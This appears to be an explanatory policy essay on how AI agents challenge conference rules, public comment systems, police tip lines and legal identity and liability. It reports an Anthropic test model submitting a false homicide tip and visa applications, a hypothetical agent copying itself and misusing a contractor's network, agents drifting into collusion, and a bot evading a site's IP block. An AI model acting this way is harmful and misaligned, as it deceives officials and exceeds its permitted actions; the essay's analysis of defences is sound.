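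Agents4Science required AI agents to do most of the research and writing, and authors had to disclose what people had contributed. It excluded papers that depended heavily on people's laboratory work. Authors could not reply to their reviewers, but they could submit the same paper elsewhere. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes the first reviewers as AI systems based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which received sample reviews from ICLR as a guide. People then assessed the top papers. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* lists the AI and human scores for both accepted and rejected papers, and a score for how independently the AI had worked.

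The conference accepted 48 of 314 papers, or 15 per cent, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*. *The Denario project* (2025), whose system produced one of the accepted papers, gives a lower total of around 250 submissions, perhaps because it leaves out incomplete ones. It adds that only five of the 48 were entirely AI-generated. Because most of the accepted papers were joint work, they are weak evidence of what agents can do alone. Authors at this conference also had a reason to exaggerate the AI's share, whereas the usual temptation is to understate it.

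Some of the faults were factual. A team studying San Francisco's towing fees found that its AI kept giving the wrong date for a rule change, and a person had to check the original source. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who helped review the papers, said those she read were technically correct but neither interesting nor important. Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by AI* quotes Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, warning that such systems can report effects that aren't real. In Science Media Centre Spain's *They are organising the first scientific conference with AI systems as authors* (2025), Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney called the idea of such a conference at best "an amusing curiosity".

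That seems too dismissive, because anyone can compare the AI reviews with the human ones, which is impossible where people hide what they used. But the models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the faults are a poor guide to how they would perform at a similar conference now.

### AI-written papers before human reviewers

In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its AI system to an ICLR workshop, to test the system on human reviewers. ICLR's leaders and the workshop's organisers had consented. The reviewers knew that three of the workshop's 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three, about a training method that had failed to help, scored well enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it before publication, as it had agreed.

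This test was easier than it may sound, because Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger batch and workshops accept a much bigger share of papers than the main conference. Sakana itself judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard, and it found mistakes in the citations.

Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, sent AI-generated papers to ICLR workshops that year without asking first. Some academics objected that the companies were using unpaid reviewers to test their products. Reviewers did much the same work on Sakana's papers, but only Sakana had given the organisers a chance to refuse or set terms.

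A more recent paper was submitted in the ordinary way. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI system of that name to extend a method for training neural networks. They checked and edited the manuscript, then submitted it to ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, which accepted it for a talk in the main conference. They present the system as a tool and themselves as the authors, responsible for every claim, so an organiser who admits AI on these terms always has a person to question about a mistake.

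### When to admit, separate or exclude

Correspondence chess seems to work much better as research than as sport. Nickel, who complained about the draws, also wrote that knowledge of several chess openings had never advanced so fast. An institution that mainly wants good results, such as a mathematics journal, can likewise admit AI work if someone can check it. It will probably still need to limit submissions, because reviewing a paper takes no less time when the journal stops asking who wrote it.

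If the contest itself is the point, excluding AI is best wherever the organiser can supervise players at an acceptable cost, which is realistic in tournament halls and in online events with prize money. A separate league or a label is worth adding when it gives bot owners something they want, but it only works alongside the ban. Admitting AI openly makes sense if organisers can't supervise players effectively and people still differ in how well they use the software. Both conditions held in correspondence chess for years, but organisers who follow its example should expect to keep changing the rules as the software improves. Some contests need further limits, such as the cap on AlphaStar's actions. In poker for money, admitting bots to every table would probably drive away the casual players who pay for the game.

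Schools and chess clubs care more about what people learn, and a complete ban on AI would be a mistake there. A study summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research* used the gradual spread of early chess computers to measure their effect on players. People who had few human training partners improved by practising against the machines, though they didn't learn to exploit typically human mistakes. These players still chose their own moves, whereas a pupil who lets the engine choose only practises using an engine. A teacher can therefore allow AI as an opponent or a critic, but keep it out of the exercise itself and the exam.

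Different institutions can need different rules for the same piece of work. A doctoral student's proof is useful to other mathematicians even if an AI agent found it, so a journal could publish it with the agent's part disclosed. The student's university could still refuse to count it towards a degree, which is supposed to certify what the student can do.

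## Checking public comments and tip lines before agents arrive

Chess federations, poker sites and academic conferences mostly changed their rules after software had already broken them. A public office can look for the same weaknesses earlier, because many of them are visible in the procedure itself. An official could check any procedure in six steps:

1. State what the procedure is for, as a result the office wants and not as a list of forms and deadlines.
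2. List the facts about participants that it relies on. The five assumptions are a good starting list: limited skill, costly effort, human speed, separate persons, and someone who intends each act and can be held to account.
3. Ask which of these facts agents would change.
4. Estimate how many submissions could then arrive, and compare that with how many the staff can handle.
5. Choose a response, and work out what it would cost honest people.
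6. Test the response with agents before relying on it.

An office that starts at the fifth step may buy an identity check it doesn't need, because some procedures never depended on who was writing.

### What public comments are for

US federal agencies publish most of their draft regulations and invite anyone to comment, often for 60 days. An agency must consider the comments and answer the significant points, which are roughly those that could change the rule if correct. If it ignores one, a court may strike the rule down. The agency has to answer each significant point once, however many people raise it, so ten thousand people who write that a rule on dialysis machines is too expensive give it no more points to answer than a single nurse who notices that the rule would accidentally ban a safe machine.

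The purpose of public comments is therefore to find facts and arguments that the agency missed. This depends less than an election does on each participant being a separate person, and hardly at all on human speed, since the agency waits for the deadline anyway. It depends heavily on effort and skill, because few people could or would write a detailed technical objection. It also depends on honesty, because when someone writes that a rule would close their clinic, the agency often has no easy way to check that the clinic exists.

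Agents most change how much effort and skill a submission takes. They can also make it easier to invent clinics and to pose as many people at once. Posing as many people matters mainly because politicians and campaigners like to quote comment totals as a sign of public support, even though the law doesn't count comments as votes. This gives them a reason to inflate the totals.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

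In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The agency received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

Both sides benefited from fake comments. About 8.5 million came from a pro-repeal campaign on which Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). That is about 49 cents per comment. The money went to marketing companies that collect people's personal details. In a statement quoted by WBFO (2021), Attorney General Letitia James said these companies lured people to websites with free gifts, then took their identities and fabricated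 their responses. *AG Report* (2021), from Today's General Counsel, notes that investigators found no evidence that the internet providers knew of the fraud. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* puts the penalties and surrendered profits at $4.4 million.

Another 9.3 million fake comments opposed the repeal of net neutrality. One college student in California apparently submitted 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

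None of this required AI. More than 21 million of the comments, or 96 per cent, showed signs of search-and-replace, in which a program swaps phrases in and out of a template, according to the abstract of a 2019 study by Max Weiss, reproduced on the research site beSpacific. A template with five gaps and ten possible phrases for each gap produces 100,000 different letters.

The 96 per cent covers all template comments, including those sent by real people who pressed a button on a campaign's website, as they have every right to do. If both figures are correct, at least 3 million template comments were not among those the Attorney General counted as fake.

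### Comments written by language models

In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss tested whether a language model could write comments that didn't look like copies. Weiss was a Harvard undergraduate who wanted federal agencies to understand the risk they were taking, according to the Harvard Gazette (2020). Weiss's bot submitted 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, through a federal website. The bot stopped when its comments made up more than half of all those submitted, and Weiss then withdrew them.

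According to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019), the website blocked one of the internet addresses the bot was using but accepted comments from the others. Weiss also asked 108 people who had passed a test in spotting machine-written text to sort 26 comments by whether a person or a machine had written them. They were right 49 per cent of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing. So even in 2019, people couldn't reliably tell who had written a comment by reading it. Weiss withdrew the bot's comments before they could affect the decision, so the experiment didn't show whether they would have changed it.

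In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) judged that it was unlikely to cause new problems for public comments because agencies already had safeguards. This was largely right about fake support, since the FCC had already received millions of fake comments produced without AI. But it underestimated the extra work for staff. They can read a template once and set aside the copies, but they can't do that when a language model gives every comment its own wording and arguments.

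Campaigns have since begun to use such tools. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, narrowly rejected limits on gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI-powered campaigning. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that when staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written the emails. That is too few replies to estimate how many emails were false, and the board may have voted the same way without the campaign. The denials also suggest that some emails used people's names without their consent, which would be just as serious if a person had written every word.

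Objector, a British service also from 2025, searches a planning application for grounds to object and drafts a letter for a resident to send. Here the resident really does oppose the building, so the letter isn't fraudulent, but the planning office still has to read it.

### What five readers can handle

Suppose an agency has five people to read comments, and each can read 100 a day, or about one every five minutes. A 60-day comment period has about 42 working days, so they can read 5 × 100 × 42 = 21,000 comments before it ends.

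Whether that is enough depends on how many of the comments are different, as well as how many there are:

| Comments received | Texts to read | Working days for five readers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 individual comments and 90,000 copies of 30 letters | 10,030 | 20 |
| 100,000 individual comments | 100,000 | 200 |
| 22 million individual comments | 22,000,000 | 44,000 |

The last row represents about 176 years of work. Nobody has yet sent an agency 22 million comments that all differ, but a much smaller campaign could overwhelm these readers. Filling their whole capacity would cost about $10,000 at the 2017 price of 49 cents per comment, or $210 if an agent could write and submit each comment for one cent.

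The agency can't stop reading at 21,000, because the nurse's comment might be number 21,001. It could give itself more time, since the law doesn't require it to finish reading when the comment period closes. But a flood of comments would then delay the rule, which may be what its opponents want.

### Identity checks, grouping and random samples

*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article in the Administrative Law Review, notes that agencies can receive millions of comments, often from organised campaigns, and that some may carry false names or come from bots. Mass campaigns, false names and bots can occur together, but they call for different responses. A campaign of real people is legitimate. Using a stolen name harms its owner, even if the comment is excellent, because the public record then attributes to that person an opinion they may not hold.

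An identity check deals with stolen and invented names. The least demanding kind emails the commenter a confirmation link. That would catch some impersonation, but a bot can open email accounts in bulk and click the links itself. Requiring an official document is much stronger and would have made the student's 7.7 million comments very hard to submit. It would also keep out honest people without one and deter employees who want to describe a fault in their own company's product. If a check had made one person in twenty give up in 2017, about 200,000 of the roughly 4 million genuine comments would have been lost. Schemes that prove someone is a real person without revealing who they are could reduce this loss. A cap on comments per person, like the caps that conferences put on papers, would work only with some such check.

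None of this reduces the reading if 100,000 real people each ask an agent to write a comment, but grouping the comments does. Software can match them by wording or meaning, so that staff answer each point once. Grouping adds no work for honest commenters when they write, and the agency never has to decide who used AI.

An unusual point can disappear into a large group. Suppose the software puts the nurse's comment among 5,000 that call the dialysis rule too expensive, because she also mentions the price. If staff read 300 comments chosen at random from the group, they have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a point that appears in 1 per cent of the comments, but only a 6 per cent chance of seeing hers. The software therefore needs to extract the separate points from every comment, and staff should read the odd ones first. An agent that invents a thousand odd points would still cause trouble,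 though staff can reject a bad argument without finding out who made it.

Agencies that want to know what the public thinks should survey a random sample. A sample of 1,000 people will usually give a result within about 3 percentage points of the figure for the whole population, provided that those who decline don't differ much from those who answer. Bots can't volunteer, because the agency picks the participants, although some participants might let an AI agent fill in their answers. But a sample is expensive, and it leaves out everyone who wasn't picked, which would almost certainly include the nurse.

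The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, recommends accurate checks for human activity that respect privacy and accessibility, more public hearings, and regular surveys of people who have used a government service. Hearings make it hard to pose as a thousand people, but they favour those who live nearby and can take time off work. The institute also wants agencies to have the power to disregard comments shown to have been sent fraudulently by automated systems. That power would be safest if agencies disregarded only the false signature and still considered the content of the comment, because a bot might correctly point out that a rule bans a safe machine.

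For an ordinary draft regulation, grouping is probably the best first response, because it protects the purpose of the procedure while burdening honest people the least. The agency could add a confirmation email to protect people's names, and use a survey when public opinion matters to the decision. It should also stop presenting the number of comments as a measure of support.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

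The same check gives a different result for a police tip line. At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, someone appeared to send the Philadelphia police a tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a public website about unsolved killings. It began, "I may have information regarding this case." The writer recalled a person "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

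Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the tip, and there had been no sighting. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) explains that Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the website hadn't published a description for anyone to match, and the model left the name and contact fields empty.

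The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the centre that vets tips. The police did not explain why, so we can't tell whether a more convincing tip would have got through. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and the police say it told them on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip until then.

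Anthropic said in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". It shut down the automated test and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It also said that Claude seemed to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

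If that is right, harsher penalties for lying to the police would not have prevented the tip. Such penalties deter people who know they are lying and fear the consequences. Here no user meant to deceive, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip until September. The tip line had relied on people rarely writing to the police about a stranger's murder without a reason, but a program working through example tasks can send a tip without one.

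One false tip does little harm, but checking a tip takes much longer than reading a comment. Suppose a homicide unit gets ten tips a week and spends two hours on each. Another hundred tips a week would add 200 hours of work, enough to occupy five detectives full time.

An identity check would be a poor response, because some witnesses will speak only if they can stay anonymous. The police could instead add a page that warns that the form goes to real investigators and asks the sender to confirm that they are reporting something they know. This would take a witness a few seconds and might well stop an agent that has stumbled on the form during a test, but not one whose principal wanted to mislead the police. The police could also ask about unpublished details of the killing. A real witness who saw only a car might not know the answers, so it would be better to use the answers to decide which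 tips to check first than to throw any away.

Anthropic's tests also produced 20 applications for temporary US visas, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Officials had processed none of them when the error was discovered. Visa applicants usually have to attend an interview, where these applications would probably have failed, but a tip line has no such step. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications prompted the first action by the White House's new AI task force. The White House also introduced a requirement to report AI incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Prompt reports would let an office remove false records sooner, but a company can report only the incidents it has noticed.

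### Trying out the procedure

The sixth step also needs care, because the Philadelphia tip came from a test on a live website. An office should build a private copy of its form and test agents on that. One agent could help a resident who has a real point to make. Another could try to submit a thousand comments under different names, and a third could receive only a vague instruction to try out forms. People should test the copy too, including some who rely on screen readers, so the office can learn how many honest users its defences block.

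Even if none of 300 false comments gets through, the true success rate could be as high as 1 per cent, because a defence that lets through 1 per cent would still stop all 300 about one time in twenty. At a 1 per cent success rate, somebody who made 2 million attempts could get about 20,000 comments accepted, nearly as many as the five readers can handle. The office would also have to repeat the test as new models appear.

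Grouping needs a separate test. The office could hide twenty useful points, each made only once, among 100,000 machine-written comments and count how many of those points the readers find.

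## Identity, duties and liability for AI agents

The Philadelphia police learned who had sent the false tip only because Anthropic told them. Otherwise, they might have had nobody to question. Most of the sanctions organisers use, such as bans, fines and public disgrace, also work only if the offender is still there to suffer them. A banned chess player has one name and one career, but people can copy, rename or delete an AI agent in seconds.

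Suppose an agent that sells second-hand kettles can make an extra $20 by describing a broken one as working, and the marketplace catches half of these frauds. If the marketplace only closes the agent's account, and a new account costs $1, the expected penalty is 50 cents and the fraud is profitable. If it bans the principal, who earns $500 a year there, the expected penalty is at least $250.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to show how hard it could be to find the principal. A man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and calls on other companies' agents for help. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The agents that examined the routers no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy listed in the log.

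Identifying AI agents involves two problems. The first, "thin" identity, is connecting each action to a human principal. The second, "thick" identity, is telling the agents apart, so that a court could penalise the one responsible.

### What agency law expects of an agent

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as estate agents and company directors. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt compares AI agents with these human ones. The comparison is only an analogy, because US law requires an agent to be a person or an organisation, but it shows how much the usual methods of control depend on human motives.

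An estate agent on commission wants a high price because the commission rises with it. A commission gives an AI agent no incentive unless someone designs the agent to seek money, and then it might put its own balance ahead of its principal's. Many of an AI agent's failures also come from incompetence, which a bonus doesn't fix. Monitoring is difficult because a person can't review thousands of quick decisions, and doing so would defeat the purpose of delegating them. Other AI systems could monitor the agent, but they can fail too. Prison and shame don't necessarily deter an AI agent either. Kolt does see one advantage over human agents, since software can automatically keep a detailed record of what it does.

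Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful about penalties. They argue that a capable agent will avoid anything that obstructs its goal, so an agent that needs to buy computing time has a reason to avoid fines. But the penalty has to reach the right target. They compare agents to identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins share everything, one can take the punishment while the other carries on. A court that fined one copy of an agent would have the same problem if the other copies were pursuing the same goal.

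For now it is easier to penalise people than AI agents, but using agency law to decide which people would reward companies for not supervising their agents. Under that law, a principal who has less control over an agent is usually less likely to be liable for the harm it does. Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the Philadelphia case, the answer to both questions is Anthropic, which ran the test and was able to shut it down.

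Kolt also borrows a rule that makes principals liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. That rule covers only foreseeable harm, and AI agents often do things nobody predicted. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) answers that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact way it happened was. It was surely foreseeable that a program filling in forms on random websites would eventually send somebody false information, even though nobody could have predicted a tip about that particular street.

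### Registering the owner or the agent

Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity is an invention. Chinese rulers imposed surnames more than two thousand years ago to tax people, and companies today must register before they can sue. AI agents have no equivalent. Governments could require a person or company to register each agent and answer for everything it does. This rule would be simple, but it would make people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control, which the law rarely does.

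Alternatively, the agent could become a legal person that others can sue, but it would then need assets for a court to seize. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", which identifiable people own and AI agents run. It can act only by using a digital certificate, so every contract can be traced to the owners. The agent in charge can give other agents limited permissions, and has a reason to choose them carefully because they could waste the corporation's money. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run corporations to go bankrupt, leaving those whose agents work towards consistent goals. This prediction is plausible but so far only theoretical.

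A corporation with little money would have little reason to be careful. Suppose it owns $10,000 and each year has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 million loss. A precaution that costs $500 and halves the risk would save victims an average of $5,000 a year, but would save the corporation only $50, because the corporation can't lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does with drivers.

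A registry could also record agents' past behaviour. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should be blacklisted permanently. They also warn that agents might erase or falsify their records, and raise the possibility of letting agents trade these records. If trading were allowed, a fraudster could buy a trusted agent's record and use that reputation to commit one large theft.

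### One purchase through an identifier scheme

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare linking an agent to its owner with putting a number plate on a car. Other drivers can see the number, but only certain authorities can look up the owner's name. They would also give each running copy of an agent its own identifier. This identifier could carry certificates about the agent, such as which tools it can use, and link any helpers the agent creates back to it.

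China has built a national scheme on similar lines. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, described it shortly before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026. They work for organisations involved in it, and they had no results from real use to report. Suppose a trader's agent uses the scheme to sell kettles and never delivers them:

1. The trader proves her identity once, through a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
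2. Her agent has a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key, which it uses to sign its actions. She registers the public key and accepts a digital credential that links the agent to a code standing for her.
3. The State Information Center, a separate government body, can connect the agent to the code but doesn't know her name. The ministry knows her name but not which agent is hers. The agent also gets a readable address from the body that manages China's internet names.
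4. When the agent offers kettles on a marketplace that requires identification, it presents signed proof of its credential. The marketplace checks the proof and learns that a verified person or company is behind the agent, but not which one.
5. After the fraud, the marketplace's records show which agent made the sale. An authority with legal power to investigate obtains the code from the State Information Center and the matching name from the ministry.
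6. If the credential is revoked, the agent fails the next check, wherever a site checks.

He and colleagues argue that victims need this way to get a name because someone can observe everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue. But it identifies only whoever registered the agent, who may be standing in for the real culprit. Websites may also choose not to check. Those that check every request can trace more of them, but can also build a longer history of what each agent has done.

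### Proof of being one person

Many organisers don't need to know participants' names. The kettle shop only needs to know that its forty customers are forty different people. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, proposes a credential for this. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't already received one. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without showing which one. The website receives a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit, so it can refuse a second account. Other websites receive different pseudonyms, so they can't combine their records, and even the issuer can't tell where people use their credentials.

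Proof of personhood would enforce "one per customer", but it wouldn't show whether a person or an agent was shopping, because people could let their agents use their credentials. It also can't help a victim find a fraudster, since it hides the user's name from everyone. Police investigating the kettle fraud would need something like the Chinese scheme, while a tip line for anonymous witnesses would do better with proof of personhood or no check at all.

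### Anonymity, documents and rented credentials

The Chinese scheme hides the name of an agent's owner only by splitting the records between two government bodies. He and colleagues admit that a state able to compel both bodies can identify anyone, but argue that its demands would at least leave a trail at both. Separating the records protects a trader's identity from a marketplace much better than it protects a dissident's from the government. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names, much as internet providers hold their customers' details. They accept that even the threat of exposure could discourage whistleblowers, and that some uses of agents should therefore stay anonymous.

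Any scheme that relies on official papers excludes people who have none. Accepting several issuers, such as a bank, a university or a local library, would let more people in, but it would also let some people hold several credentials. That tradeoff may be reasonable. With five issuers, one person could open five accounts on a ticket site, far fewer than the average of almost 1,270 held by each of the five brokers in the FTC's complaint against Ticketmaster.

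Large platforms are likely to decide whether systems for identifying agents are widely adopted. Chan and colleagues note that people already use a Google account to log in to many other sites, and that identifying agents could be a natural extension. But a company that suspended someone's account could then shut their agent out of much of the internet. A platform with its own shopping agent could also be slow to recognise a competitor's. Independent certifiers can be unreliable too. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking their policies, and one study found that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

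Chan and colleagues propose encouraging agents to identify themselves by giving them a separate way to access websites, with simpler pages and higher rate limits. This might have appealed to Perplexity, but only if Amazon had promised to allow Perplexity's agent on its site.

Owners can lose credentials to thieves or rent them out. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a cryptographic key doesn't prove who is using it or whether someone has altered the agent's code. It proposes tying the agent to its operator's biometrics, such as a face or fingerprint, and to the exact program it runs. That should make theft harder, but an owner who rents out a credential would also be willing to provide the fingerprint.

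Even if people can rent credentials, large-scale abuse would still be expensive. The student who apparently sent the FCC 7.7 million comments would have needed 7.7 million credentials if each allowed one comment. Renting them at $5 each would have cost $38.5 million. Penalties for lending could raise the price further. A 1 per cent chance of a $1,000 fine is an expected loss of $10, which is more than the lender would earn from a $5 rent. However, lenders would be hard to catch, because proof of personhood conceals who they are.

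### Agents that obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes building agents that refuse to break important laws even when their principals tell them to. For example, a ticket-buying agent would refuse to open a second account to get round a purchase limit. This would prevent some harm without anyone having to trace or punish the agent. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a wider project called legal alignment, which covers legal principles and methods of reasoning as well as rules.

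A law-following agent first has to know what the law is. In March 2026 a judge decided that Perplexity's agent was probably breaking the law when it entered customers' Amazon accounts, and in August an appeals court disagreed. A law-following agent might have stopped shopping on Amazon after the first ruling and resumed after the second. Developers would also have to decide whether the agent should obey private rules, such as a website's terms of service. If it obeyed every website's terms, Amazon could exclude it by adding a ban on agents to its own terms.

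An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that putting laws into an agent is not enough, because laws work through people's daily habits of complying, complaining and refusing to deal with cheats. It recommends giving agents "normative competence", the ability to notice disapproval, work out its cause and behave differently next time. For example, an agent that notices a planning office has begun to ignore its long letters might write shorter ones.

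Even a considerate agent can't see what all the others are doing. Suppose 2,000 residents each have a registered, law-abiding agent that objects to five planning applications a month. The planning office then gets 10,000 lawful letters a month from real people, and nobody is liable. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in markets, where agents that each pass a safety test alone can drift into collusion when they interact. It proposes monitoring the whole group and using rewards and penalties to make good behaviour each agent's best choice. At the planning office, a cap on letters or software that groups similar objections would do more good than another check on individual agents.

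### Easterbrook's horse

In 1996 the US judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject didn't deserve to be a separate field. Courts hear cases about people who buy horses and people who are kicked by them, but he thought a course on "the law of the horse" would be shallow. Students would learn more, he said, from studying property, contracts and torts in general. Lessig borrowed the phrase for the title of his reply, which argued that cyberspace did have something general to teach, because software regulates behaviour alongside law and lawmakers can change what software allows.

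Two cases that Blycha and colleagues cite support Easterbrook's approach to AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information its chatbot had given a passenger, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a US court let a claim proceed that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. Neither case needed a special AI law. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, likewise thinks the key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans. The ruling that Perplexity's shopping agent is a tool fits this view.

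But everyone knew whose chatbot it was. General law seems good at deciding who should pay once the people behind an agent are known, and much worse at finding them. An identifier scheme is the kind of change Lessig had in mind, because it alters the software so that ordinary law can work again. So it seems sensible to write new rules for identifying agents, and to rely on existing law for most questions of blame until it clearly fails. Blycha and colleagues want to go further, with a registry that software would use to check an agent's legal authority each time the agent acts. They designed such a system, so they have an interest in finding the present law inadequate.

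### Rules in place by late 2026

No jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents in April 2026, according to *AI Identity* (2026). The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk but doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. The Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. This helps someone chatting with an agent, but doesn't clearly oblige the agent to identify itself to a shop's website. Financial regulators have gone further by requiring labels on trading algorithms.

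More general laws fill part of the gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software and takes into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone whose agent overpaid for a kettle. In California, since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

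California and New York also have laws on the most powerful AI models. As Kolt notes in *Superintelligence and Law*, both refer to a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, such as theft or extortion. The laws mainly address catastrophic risk, not everyday disputes. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case may show how much care a court expects from an agent's developer.

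Governments have done more to identify people than to identify AI agents. EU countries must offer their residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet lets its holder choose what to reveal, and it could become the first step of an agent identity scheme like China's. As of April, the United States had no federal law on AI identity.

The industry has moved faster with technical standards. The Model Context Protocol sets out how agents connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol how they communicate with one another. Blycha and colleagues point out that such standards can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A shop could confirm that an agent was allowed to place an order and still not know whom to sue if the payment was fraudulent.
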